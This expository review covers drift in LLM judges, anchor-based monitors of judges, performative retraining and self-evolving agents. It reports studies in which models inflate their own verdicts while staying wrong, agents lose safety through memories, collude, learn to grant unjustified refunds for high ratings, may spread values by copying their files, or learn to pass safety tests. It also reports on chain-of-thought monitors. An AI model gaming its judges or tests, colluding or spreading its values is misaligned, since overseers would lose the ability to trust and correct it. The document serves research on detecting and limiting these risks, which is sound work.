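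If only b changes, every item moves by the same amount before the conversion, and the order stays the same. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin, and recalibrating the scores can correct it. If the weights change, the order can change too. For example, a judge might rate messages for hostile intent and for the hurt they cause. One message gets 4 and 1, and another gets 2 and 3. With equal weights, both total 5. If a new version counts hurt twice, the totals become 6 and 8. No conversion table can turn an old score of 5 into both 6 and 8, so the operator has to score the messages again.

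The judge can also lose resolution, giving different items nearly the same score, as the Mistral judge did when it gave 93 percent of proposals one score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores. On a separate set of code reviews, the same version still distinguished good items from bad. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding such a judge, and suggest that about 200 trial calls on labeled examples can show which of the three problems a new version has.

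### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding training, a model produces answers and also supplies the score that it learns from. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, uses the model's own log-probability as the reward for answer y to question x:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

The subscript t matters because each round of training changes the scorer. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.6, the reward is −0.51. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the reward for the same answer rises to −0.11, whether or not the answer is right.

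Judging its own answers can help a model improve. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which one model answers, judges its answers, and then judges its own judgments. The resulting model's verdicts agreed with human evaluators more often than those of a model trained by plain self-rewarding, although the gains slowed in later rounds. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a judge that changes with the model to a frozen copy of the original model. It hypothesizes that the frozen judge may make training more stable, even if it is the weaker judge.

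In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) shows how far a model's verdicts on its own answers can depart from the truth. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on grade-school math problems with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed, rewarding them according to their own verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent. Zhou could measure this gap because the problems had known answers, which the judge never saw. Even when judges from three model families had to agree, they accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers.

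No one has a definitive set of correct labels for cruelty, so if the filter trained on its own verdicts in the same way, the operator would see the rise to 94 percent but have no simple way to find out about the 20. Adding more models to check the judge may not help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model judges in a chain can come to agree with one another while departing from human judgment. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, raise a similar concern about training in which models and their evaluators adapt to each other.

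### Rubrics whose wording stays the same

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a judge to apply. Because its text can stay the same, it may seem to provide a fixed standard. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that a criterion's meaning can still shift during training, which they call "semantic drift". They give three causes:

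- The model's answers change, so a criterion such as "factual accuracy" applies to different kinds of answer.
- The model learns to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose.
- Training changes the judge that applies the criterion.

To measure semantic drift, they propose that developers score a fixed set of reference answers at the start and again during training:

Drift(c, t) = 1 − corr(s_t, s_0)

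Here s_0 and s_t are the original and current scores on criterion c, and corr is their correlation. The drift is close to 0 if the judge still ranks the answers as it did at first, and close to 1 if the new scores have no relation to the old ones.

This measure can reveal a change in the judge, but it is a poor test for the other two causes. A judge that hasn't changed will give fixed answers roughly the same scores, even if the model in training has learned to exploit the rubric's wording. An unchanged judge may also score the same answer differently from run to run, so the operator needs to know how much its scores normally vary.

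Like AUC, correlation does not detect a uniform change in severity, even one that changes how many messages the judge flags. In Sunkavalli's study, all 12 judges' correlations with human scores on the Portuguese essays lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity differed by as much as 219 points. If a judge gives every reference answer the same score, the correlation is undefined.

Shan and Shao acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure empirically. Their evidence for semantic drift is also limited. They cite EvoLM, a system whose rubrics changed during training from a general request for mathematical accuracy to a statement that the answer is 144. The wording changed too, so the example doesn't show that a fixed text acquired a new meaning.

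### Testing the judge against stored human labels

Li built a continuous monitor around an anchor set, a stored set of human-labeled examples. The monitor attributes an alarm either to the judge or to the system the judge evaluates.

In Li's main monitor, a cheap model scores every output, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm is raised when the system's quality seems to have fallen. The alarm can also go off if the judge becomes stricter, so Li adds an anchor set that people label before monitoring begins. After every few outputs, the monitor picks one anchor at random and the current judge scores it again.

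If y is the judge's new score for an anchor and h is the stored human label, both between 0 and 1, the monitor calculates

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The value g expresses the gap between judge and human on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means exact agreement. The baseline q_0 is the original judge's average g over the whole anchor set. The monitor tests only whether the average gap has changed, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people at the start.

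The test works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, it multiplies its wealth by

e = 1 + λ(q_0 − g)

The bet size λ can depend on past anchors but not on the one about to be scored, and an upper limit on λ keeps wealth from going below zero. A second series of bets, with g − q_0 in place of q_0 − g, tests whether the judge has become more lenient. If the judge scores several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, each quality has its own two series of bets.

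For example, suppose the judge scores only cruelty, with q_0 = 0.5 and λ = 1. A new version scores every anchor 0.2 lower than the human label, so g is 0.4 and each bet multiplies wealth by 1.1. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the alarm level is 20, and wealth passes it after 32 anchors. At one anchor for every five messages, this takes 160 messages. Real scores vary more, so detection usually takes longer. If the judge hasn't changed and g alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, each pair of bets multiplies wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so wealth slowly shrinks.

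### Why the operator can check at every step

Most statistical tests assume that someone chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate can raise a false alarm each time the operator repeats it. After 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Tests on overlapping windows of data aren't independent, so this chance grows more slowly.

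The betting process avoids this problem. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q_0 on average, so the average multiplier is

1 + λ(q_0 − q_0) = 1

The bets are then fair, and no stopping rule can raise the expected final wealth above 1. Suppose the operator stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. If this happens with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least 20p to expected wealth, so p is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however long monitoring continues. With two directions to test, the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/10.

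For R separate qualities, the alarm level is 2R/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With five qualities and a 10 percent rate, the level is 100.

### Assigning the alarm to the judge or the system

When a judge becomes stricter, the main alarm may go off before the anchors have provided enough evidence of the change. Li's method therefore waits for W more outputs, called the guard window, before attributing the alarm to the system.

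| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Before the main alarm or up to W outputs after it | Judge |
| Yes | Later, or never | System |

A change in the system can't affect the anchors, so if only the system has changed, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge stays below the permitted rate, however long the window is. A longer window only delays attributing the change to the system.

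Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, made from a collection of human-rated chatbot answers. Any change came after the first 300 outputs. The anchor set had 200 items, and the judge rescored one after every five outputs. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which made most scores slightly more lenient, by up to 0.07. The monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 outputs. The paper's comparison of several methods gives a detection rate of 97 percent, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The monitor detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs when it had 50 anchors and the judge rescored one every 20 outputs.

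This was an easy test of attribution, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a more lenient judge tends to raise them. In a harder test, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter prompt. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 outputs, and in 91 with a window of 50.

In half of these 120 runs, the system had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict, reasoning that an operator can't trust the main alarm before checking the judge. In those runs, an operator who stopped investigating after that verdict would miss a real fault in the system.

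For comparison, Li ran a z-test on a rolling window of the same anchor scores, repeating it after every new score, as is common in industry. The z-test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3 percent for the betting process. On a second data set, of summaries, the z-test's false-alarm rate was 67 percent, while the anchor method detected the new judge version in 50 of 60 runs and attributed the stricter prompt correctly in all 120 runs.

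The number of anchors has to match the sensitivity of the main monitor. When Li combined a sensitive main monitor with only 50 anchors, rescored at a quarter of the usual rate, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes to the system when all 60 came entirely from the judge. The test simulated a drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and used a guard window of 50.

### Changes that the average gap conceals

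Li's process tests the average gap across all anchors, so it has little power to detect a change that affects only one kind of message. Suppose 10 of the forum's 200 anchors are sarcastic, and a new judge scores these 0.4 lower for cruelty but scores the rest as before. The average falls by only 0.02. If the judge also scores 10 anchors containing friendly banter 0.4 higher, the average doesn't change, so the process can't detect either change.

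Shan and Shao's correlation measure would detect that sarcasm and banter had swapped places in severity, but would miss a uniform shift in severity, which the betting process detects best. An operator can calculate both from the same anchor scores. Running a separate betting process for sarcastic messages would also help, but it would need enough sarcastic anchors and a higher alarm level to account for the extra test.

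### What stored labels cannot settle

An anchor alarm shows that the judge's verdicts have moved away from the stored labels, but not whether the new verdicts are worse. If the community has decided that mocking someone's spelling is cruel, a new judge that applies that standard will depart from last year's labels and trigger an alarm. Li acknowledges this limit and recommends periodically relabeling the anchors by the current standard.

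Relabeling relies on people, whose standards may have shifted for reasons they wouldn't endorse. If today's moderators call more of the anchors cruel, they may have learned something about the harm mockery does, or they may just have seen fewer serious insults lately. The operator should therefore keep the old labels alongside the new ones and ask the moderators to explain the differences. Levari and colleagues' results suggest also presenting the anchors among the same mix of cruel and harmless messages as the first time. This should reduce one known cause of accidental change, although nobody seems to have tested it on moderators.

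Even a full explanation of a change may not settle whether it is an improvement. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common views of Western societies' growing concern with harm. Some people see it as moral progress, in which people recognize suffering they used to ignore, while others see it as oversensitivity. The two groups could agree on exactly which messages had been relabeled from harmless to cruel and still disagree about whether the new standard was better.

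Anchors also cover only the kinds of case that people had thought to label. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes how the concept of bullying has broadened since the 1970s. It originally covered repeated, intentional aggression by more powerful children against weaker ones. It now also covers adults at work, deliberate exclusion and online intimidation, and can include acts that are unintentional or happen only once. An anchor set from the 1970s would contain no online messages and would label a single cruel act as not bullying. A judge could match every label in it and still give no useful answer about a modern forum. Similarly, anchors made up of single messages cannot show how a judge treats a campaign of fifty mild jokes.

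Results on anchors may not carry over even to current messages, especially if the anchors were constructed to be clear examples. In Zhang and Yang's comparison, for example, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 differed clearly only on the constructed proposals.

Finally, anchors preserve the standard of the people who labeled them. If three moderators labeled each message and two outvoted the third, the stored label usually records only the majority's view. A judge whose verdict later matches the third moderator's appears to have drifted. But if that moderator belonged to the group that such messages tend to target, the judge may have become better at recognizing cruelty. Storing each moderator's verdict and reasons would at least show the operator that the moderators disagreed.

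### Revising the guidelines and the judge together

An organization can instead let its standard change and update the judge to match. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a workflow at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a title might suit a viewer, and judges decide whether each explanation is good enough to show. During the company's trials, at least three people rated each explanation in a weekly sample of about 300, with extra attention to newer titles. The majority verdict served as the correct label.

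The judge has to do nearly as well as the human raters. For each measure M, such as the share of bad explanations rejected, the requirement is

M(judge) ≥ mean of M(raters) − 2 × standard deviation of M(raters)

If three raters score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 against the majority, the judge needs at least 0.80. If they score 1.00, 0.85 and 0.70, it needs only 0.55. Lowering the bar this way is sensible when some weeks' samples are harder than others. But for a contested value such as cruelty, it makes the test easier to pass as people disagree more.

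The judges met this requirement throughout a five-week trial, so the automatic process for revising their rubrics never had to run. But human reviewers kept finding problems that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts. When a problem recurs, experts revise the guidelines for the human raters and then retune the judges to match. Kong and colleagues note that "one revision updates both sides of the comparison at once".

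This lets the standard cover new cases and incorporate what reviewers have learned, which a fixed anchor set can't do. But it also brings back the problem of m and l. Suppose the forum revises its guidelines to count banter between friends as cruel, and the moderators and the judge both change their verdicts on the same 100 of every 1,000 messages. If they agreed on 95 percent of messages before the revision, they will still agree on 95 percent afterwards, so the agreement rate won't show that a tenth of the verdicts have changed.

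The operator can avoid this by keeping an anchor set that nobody uses to tune the judge, and having the judge score it under both the old and new rubrics before the revision takes effect. Netflix already keeps the previous rubric so that it can undo a revision. If the new rubric changes the verdict on 12 of 200 anchors, people can read all 12. They might find that 11 mock someone's spelling, which the revision was meant to address, and that the twelfth is a kind message with news of a death, which it was not meant to affect.

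## Models that learn from data they helped to produce

The cruelty filter does not affect the messages in an anchor set, but it may change what users post on the forum. If the filter blocks most insults, some users leave and others find insults it misses. The next version then trains on messages that the current version helped to shape, and perhaps on verdicts from moderators who saw the current version's scores. Attributing part of a rise in error to the world and part to the learner no longer separates two causes, because the learner caused some of the change in the world.

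### Retraining on the model's own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each retraining finds the best model for the data that the last one produced:

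θ_next = the θ′ with the lowest average loss on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The gradient of the loss must change at a rate of at most β, the loss must curve upward everywhere by at least γ, and the data must not respond too strongly to the model. Specifically, if the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution may move by at most εd, where ε is less than γ/β. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

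Deep networks don't generally meet the curvature condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence more broadly, for any online algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. But a stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β, so retraining is certain to converge, but the model it converges to has the highest possible loss on its own data.

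### A one-number example

Suppose a single number θ describes how strict the filter is, and each retraining sets

θ_next = a + e × θ

Here e measures how strongly the new labels follow the current filter, and a is the contribution from everything else. With a = 1 and e = 0.5, a filter that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and one that starts at 10 moves to 6, 4 and 3, with both approaching 2. Whenever e is between −1 and 1, the filter settles at a/(1 − e).

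These values would arise if the moderators' own standard were 2 but seeing the filter's scores pulled their verdicts halfway toward its current strictness, θ. The labels would then reflect 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × θ, and repeated retraining would still bring the filter to the moderators' standard. A stronger pull would mainly slow the correction. If the scores pulled the verdicts 95 percent of the way, halving an error would take about 14 retrainings instead of one.

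With a = 0 and e = 1, the rule becomes θ_next = θ, so every value is a fixed point. This describes a filter that trains only on its own verdicts, as in self-rewarding training. If each retraining also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter will typically be about 1 away from its starting point after 100 retrainings, and the distance keeps growing with the square root of the number of retrainings. With a = 1 and e = 0.5, the same noise would typically leave it within about 0.12 of 2. When e = 1, nothing outside the filter pulls it back, and any constant push also accumulates. With a = 0.1, for example, the filter becomes 0.1 stricter at every retraining, without limit.

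One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples has the same form. A coin's bias depends partly on the forecast, and retraining the forecaster gives θ_next = μ + εθ, where θ is the strength of the forecast, μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The forecaster's error would be lower at θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.33, because a stronger forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In the same way, a filter could lower its measured error by bringing the moderators' verdicts closer to its own.

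### Drift detectors under feedback

Feedback can prevent a drift detector from raising an alarm. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, simulated streams in which a kind of case became more common each time the classifier gave it a certain label. DDM missed this in every scenario, because it raises an alarm only when the error rises, and the feedback can lower the error. ADWIN, which they used to monitor the inputs, reliably detected all but the weakest feedback when the classifier caused it. But an ADWIN alarm doesn't show whether the model or something outside it caused the change.

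To make that distinction, Gower-Winter and colleagues built a detector that intervenes by ignoring the classifier, assigning labels by region of the input space, and swapping them at regular intervals. If cases in a region multiply under one label but not the other, the labels are probably causing the change. On the forum, this would mean deliberately passing some insults and blocking some harmless messages, and they acknowledge that such interventions may be unethical. The method also has to run before the system reaches a stable point, because the distribution then stops changing. They tested it only on artificial feedback, and it failed on credit-card data in which fewer than 1 in 500 cases were positive.

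### Agents that learn from their own experience

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, for example by browsing websites or running code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent self-evolving if it updates its own lasting state, such as memories, rules or skills, while it operates. Such an agent learns largely from a record of its own actions, so it too helps to produce its data.

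*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined four routes to worse behavior: retraining the weights, adding memories, creating or adopting tools, and changing the workflow that organizes a task. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focused on memories. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), only the history of actions and rewards in the prompt changed. In *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), agents could revise their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools.

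| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, weights | Weights, through coding tasks the model set itself | Safety benchmark and its grader | Share of safe answers fell over 200 steps |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Strategies saved from software tasks | Weights and a risky-code benchmark | Refusals fell from 99.4 to 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow | Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimization | Weights and the same benchmark | Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6% |
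| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o on the web | Memories of harmless tasks | Weights and a set of harmful requests | Harmful requests carried out rose from 37 to 51% |
| Han and colleagues, one trained Qwen model | History of easy math problems | Weights and a set of hard problems | Tool use fell from 57 to 17%, accuracy from 59 to 45% |
| Das and colleagues, all models | Instructions, memory procedures or tools | Weights and a paired agent without updates | Safety failures in 32% of attempts, against 24% for the paired agent |

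Shao and colleagues' results on tools don't fit the table because they include no measurements from before the agents evolved. Agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. When offered outside code with hidden malicious parts, even the most cautious model refused it only about 7 percent of the time. These figures show a hazard of letting agents build and collect tools, but they don't show that the agents changed.

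### Why harmless memories can make an agent less safe

In Zhao and colleagues' household experiment, agents built memories from 269 harmless tasks in a simulated home and then faced 269 different, hazardous ones. Zhao and colleagues tested seven language models with memories collected in advance, and all seven carried out harmful requests more often on each of three benchmarks, one household and two web.

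The researchers attribute this to the memories' content, since a memory of a completed task describes how to act but seldom when to refuse. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. To check whether longer prompts alone had this effect, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of about the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 percent of the harmful web requests, close to its original 37 percent.

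Part of the rise reflects greater competence, though. Annotators examined answers that had changed from safe to unsafe. In the household test, they attributed 18 to 39 percent of these changes, depending on the model, mainly to the memory correcting the answer's format. In these cases, the agent may have seemed safe before only because it couldn't produce a usable plan.

Memories of refusals limited the rise in harmful behavior, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

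### Gradual, sudden and self-reinforcing changes

Zhao and colleagues also tested agents that kept adding memories as they worked, every 20 steps in household tasks and every 10 in web tasks. Harmful behavior rose early and stayed high. In a run of more than 800 steps, an agent based on Qwen3-32B went from carrying out about 52 percent of harmful requests to just over 55 percent. The researchers consider this a continuing decline in safety, but a rise of 3 points in one run is weak evidence for that, because their web benchmark has 657 cases and each percentage therefore has a standard error of about 2 points. The agent didn't recover on its own during the run.

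Shao and colleagues measured safety every 10 steps while two models retrained themselves, and found a gradual decline. Their customer-service agent changed much more suddenly. It seemed stable for 50 rounds, but its behavior had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Each test used only ten queries, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. The rating came from outside the agent, but it measured the customer's satisfaction, not whether the refund was justified. In the one-number example, such a signal keeps the agent from wandering but pulls it toward the wrong value.

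Han and colleagues' math agents learned a habit that was right for easy problems and applied it to hard ones. An agent lost 0.7 units for using a tool and 0.2 for reasoning without one, and it earned 1.2 units for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers had trained one model by reinforcement learning to use the tool when appropriate. After five easy problems, it used the tool less than the untrained model did and was less accurate on hard problems (45 percent against 50). Poor generalization seems a better explanation for this than the shift toward self-interest that Han and colleagues describe. Using the tool loses only 0.5 units more than reasoning without it, so on a hard problem it increases the agent's expected earnings if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

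In another experiment, eight agents each chose in each round whether to collude. If enough did, the colluders' capital grew by 20 percent, and otherwise it shrank by 20 percent. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes led more agents to join. When six or eight were necessary, early failures led fewer to join, and collusion often fell close to zero by the third round. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that repeated retraining can likewise settle at different stable points depending on where it starts. An operator who tests one group of agents may therefore learn little about another group whose first round went differently.

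### How much of the harm comes from learning

An agent's behavior varies from run to run, so an unsafe action after an update may not have been caused by the update. Das and colleagues therefore gave each task to both an evolving agent and a paired agent that could not update itself. They turned off further updates before the safety tests.

In the headline result, evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the paired agents failed none. This greatly overstates the usual difference, because an automated search had revised the test prompts to find cases where the evolving agent failed and the paired agent didn't. Across all 3,435 prompt versions the search tried, the evolving agents failed 1,105 times and the paired agents 833 times. These prompts aren't a random sample of ordinary tasks either, but the paired agents' results show that many of the failures would have happened without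 any learning.

The updates also had benefits. On the 720 selected tests, evolving agents completed 47 percent of the tasks, compared with 36 percent for the paired agents. But some updates did harm by turning a useful shortcut into a general rule. For instance, one agent created a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked, instead of by default.

A monitor that read the agents' chains of thought prevented 56 of 79 harmful outputs from one model and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It prevented about 90 percent of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory procedures, but only 55 percent when the agent had changed its tools. An agent's reasoning about using a tool can be harmless even when the tool's code contains the fault.

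### Routes to value change after release

An agent's habits can change without its values changing, but the 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that agents that keep learning after release could also acquire new values, in three ways.

The developer may lose control over what the agent learns from. Before release, the developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behavior, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever job it has, and that job may reward the wrong things. The essay compares this to people who become more manipulative when they work in sales, or less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour.

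The agent may also reflect on its goals, which can lead to value systematization. Until recently, any conclusion a model reached about its goals disappeared when the conversation ended. An agent with lasting memory can save such a conclusion and act on it months later.

Values could also spread between copies of an agent that share memories or weight updates. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that value on, so dangerous values might spread more easily than harmless ones.

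According to the essay, these risks are much greater when updates are unbounded and opaque. An update process is bounded if it can move the agent only a limited distance from the version that developers tested, and legible if people can read what the agent has learned. Both are matters of degree. A short text file of memories is fairly bounded and legible, while unrestricted changes to the weights are neither. Where the system stores an update matters a great deal, as it did with the memory table and the adapters in Wu's experiment.

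The experiments on memory suggest that storing memories as readable text helps more with undoing a change than with noticing it. Someone who read the memories in Zhao and colleagues' study one at a time would have found only instructions for harmless tasks. Text is also easy to copy, and the essay concedes that this could help an agent spread its values by copying its own files.

The essay also describes benefits. Readable memories would give overseers something to monitor besides an agent's reasoning and actions. Developers could correct an agent soon after it misbehaved in an unfamiliar situation. An agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better, provided it was honest. The essay cautions that methods for learning skills continually may not work as well for alignment. Shao and colleagues' results support this caution. They tried to repair a self-trained model with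 extra safety training, but its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

### Why an evaluation of one snapshot expires

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) starts from the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it. The test results apply to the released model because it is the one that was tested. If the model keeps learning after release, the results still apply to the tested version, but people are using a later one.

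The initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. Some users object to a refusal because they are security professionals with a legitimate need. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that objections usually come from such people and refuses less often. The results of the original test of its refusals then no longer describe how it behaves, even though no single conversation was an attack.

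*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the same concern about rules that apply to a fixed model. Updates can also be frequent. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning while in use, cites the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, whose update cycles take 1.5 to 2 hours. A weekly test of a system that changed every two hours would miss 83 of every 84 versions.

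An evaluation can also become outdated because the rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), language models repeatedly improved programs that decide who has permission to do something. After four rounds, the researchers made permission depend on a condition that no earlier test had included. Some improved programs that had just passed the old tests then failed, while the original programs still answered correctly. The improvements had removed a property that the old tests did not measure.

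### What repeated testing can restore

In that experiment, safety was restored by testing the candidates against the new rules and running only those that passed. This worked even when further edits started from an unsafe program, because the improvement came from choosing which program to run.

*DoppelVet* (2026) tested agents over ten rounds of self-updating, in which each accepted update became the starting point for the next. Without vetting, 47.41 percent of runs accepted at least one harmful update. A comparative safety check reduced this to 0.86 percent and kept 89.58 percent of the opportunities for safe updates. Both measures are needed because a check that rejected every update would accept no harmful ones but would also prevent all learning. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how many useful updates survive a check, as well as its errors and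 costs.

Even a small error rate adds up over many updates. A system that updated every two hours would update 4,380 times a year. If 1 in 100 updates were harmful and the check caught 95 percent of those, about two harmful updates would still get through each year.

The Oxford Martin initiative warns that the model may also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. An operator can keep the model from learning directly from the tests by testing a frozen copy and then discarding it. But if the operator keeps only the updates that pass, repeated selection can still favor models that do well on those particular tests. Tests that the operator hasn't used to choose updates would help reveal this.

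The initiative also suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, re-evaluating it whenever it exceeds those limits, and keeping a log of what it has learned. The limits would need to apply to the model's behavior on relevant cases, not just to how much its representations change.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

If an operator has kept a complete earlier version of the model, reinstalling it restores that version's responses to the same inputs, apart from any randomness. It also discards everything the model has learned since. Going back to last year's cruelty filter might restore its ability to recognize sarcastic pile-ons, but the filter would again allow mockery of people's spelling.

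Text memories allow more selective repairs. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to find harmful entries in an agent's stored knowledge by freezing the knowledge, removing one entry, and comparing the agent with and without it on later tasks, in five paired runs. This method suits a single bad lesson, such as the one about refunds, but is less suited to the harm that Zhao and colleagues found, which grew with the number of memories and may not depend on any single one. The Oxford Martin initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

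Telling an agent to rely less on its memories works less well than deleting them. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories only as references, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

Rolling back a model also doesn't undo its effects on the world. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the data distribution depends only on the deployed model, so reinstalling an old model would bring back the old distribution. On a real forum, however, users who left may not return, and moderators who have seen few insults for a year may keep their stricter standard. Other agents may have copied the faulty memories.

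In the one-number example, suppose the operator resets the filter to 2, but the outside contribution a has meanwhile risen from 1 to 1.5. With e = 0.5, the filter will move to 2.5, then 2.75, and eventually settle at 3. If the filter instead learns only from its own verdicts, it will stay at 2 until noise moves it again, and the operator can't tell from those verdicts whether 2 was the right version to restore.
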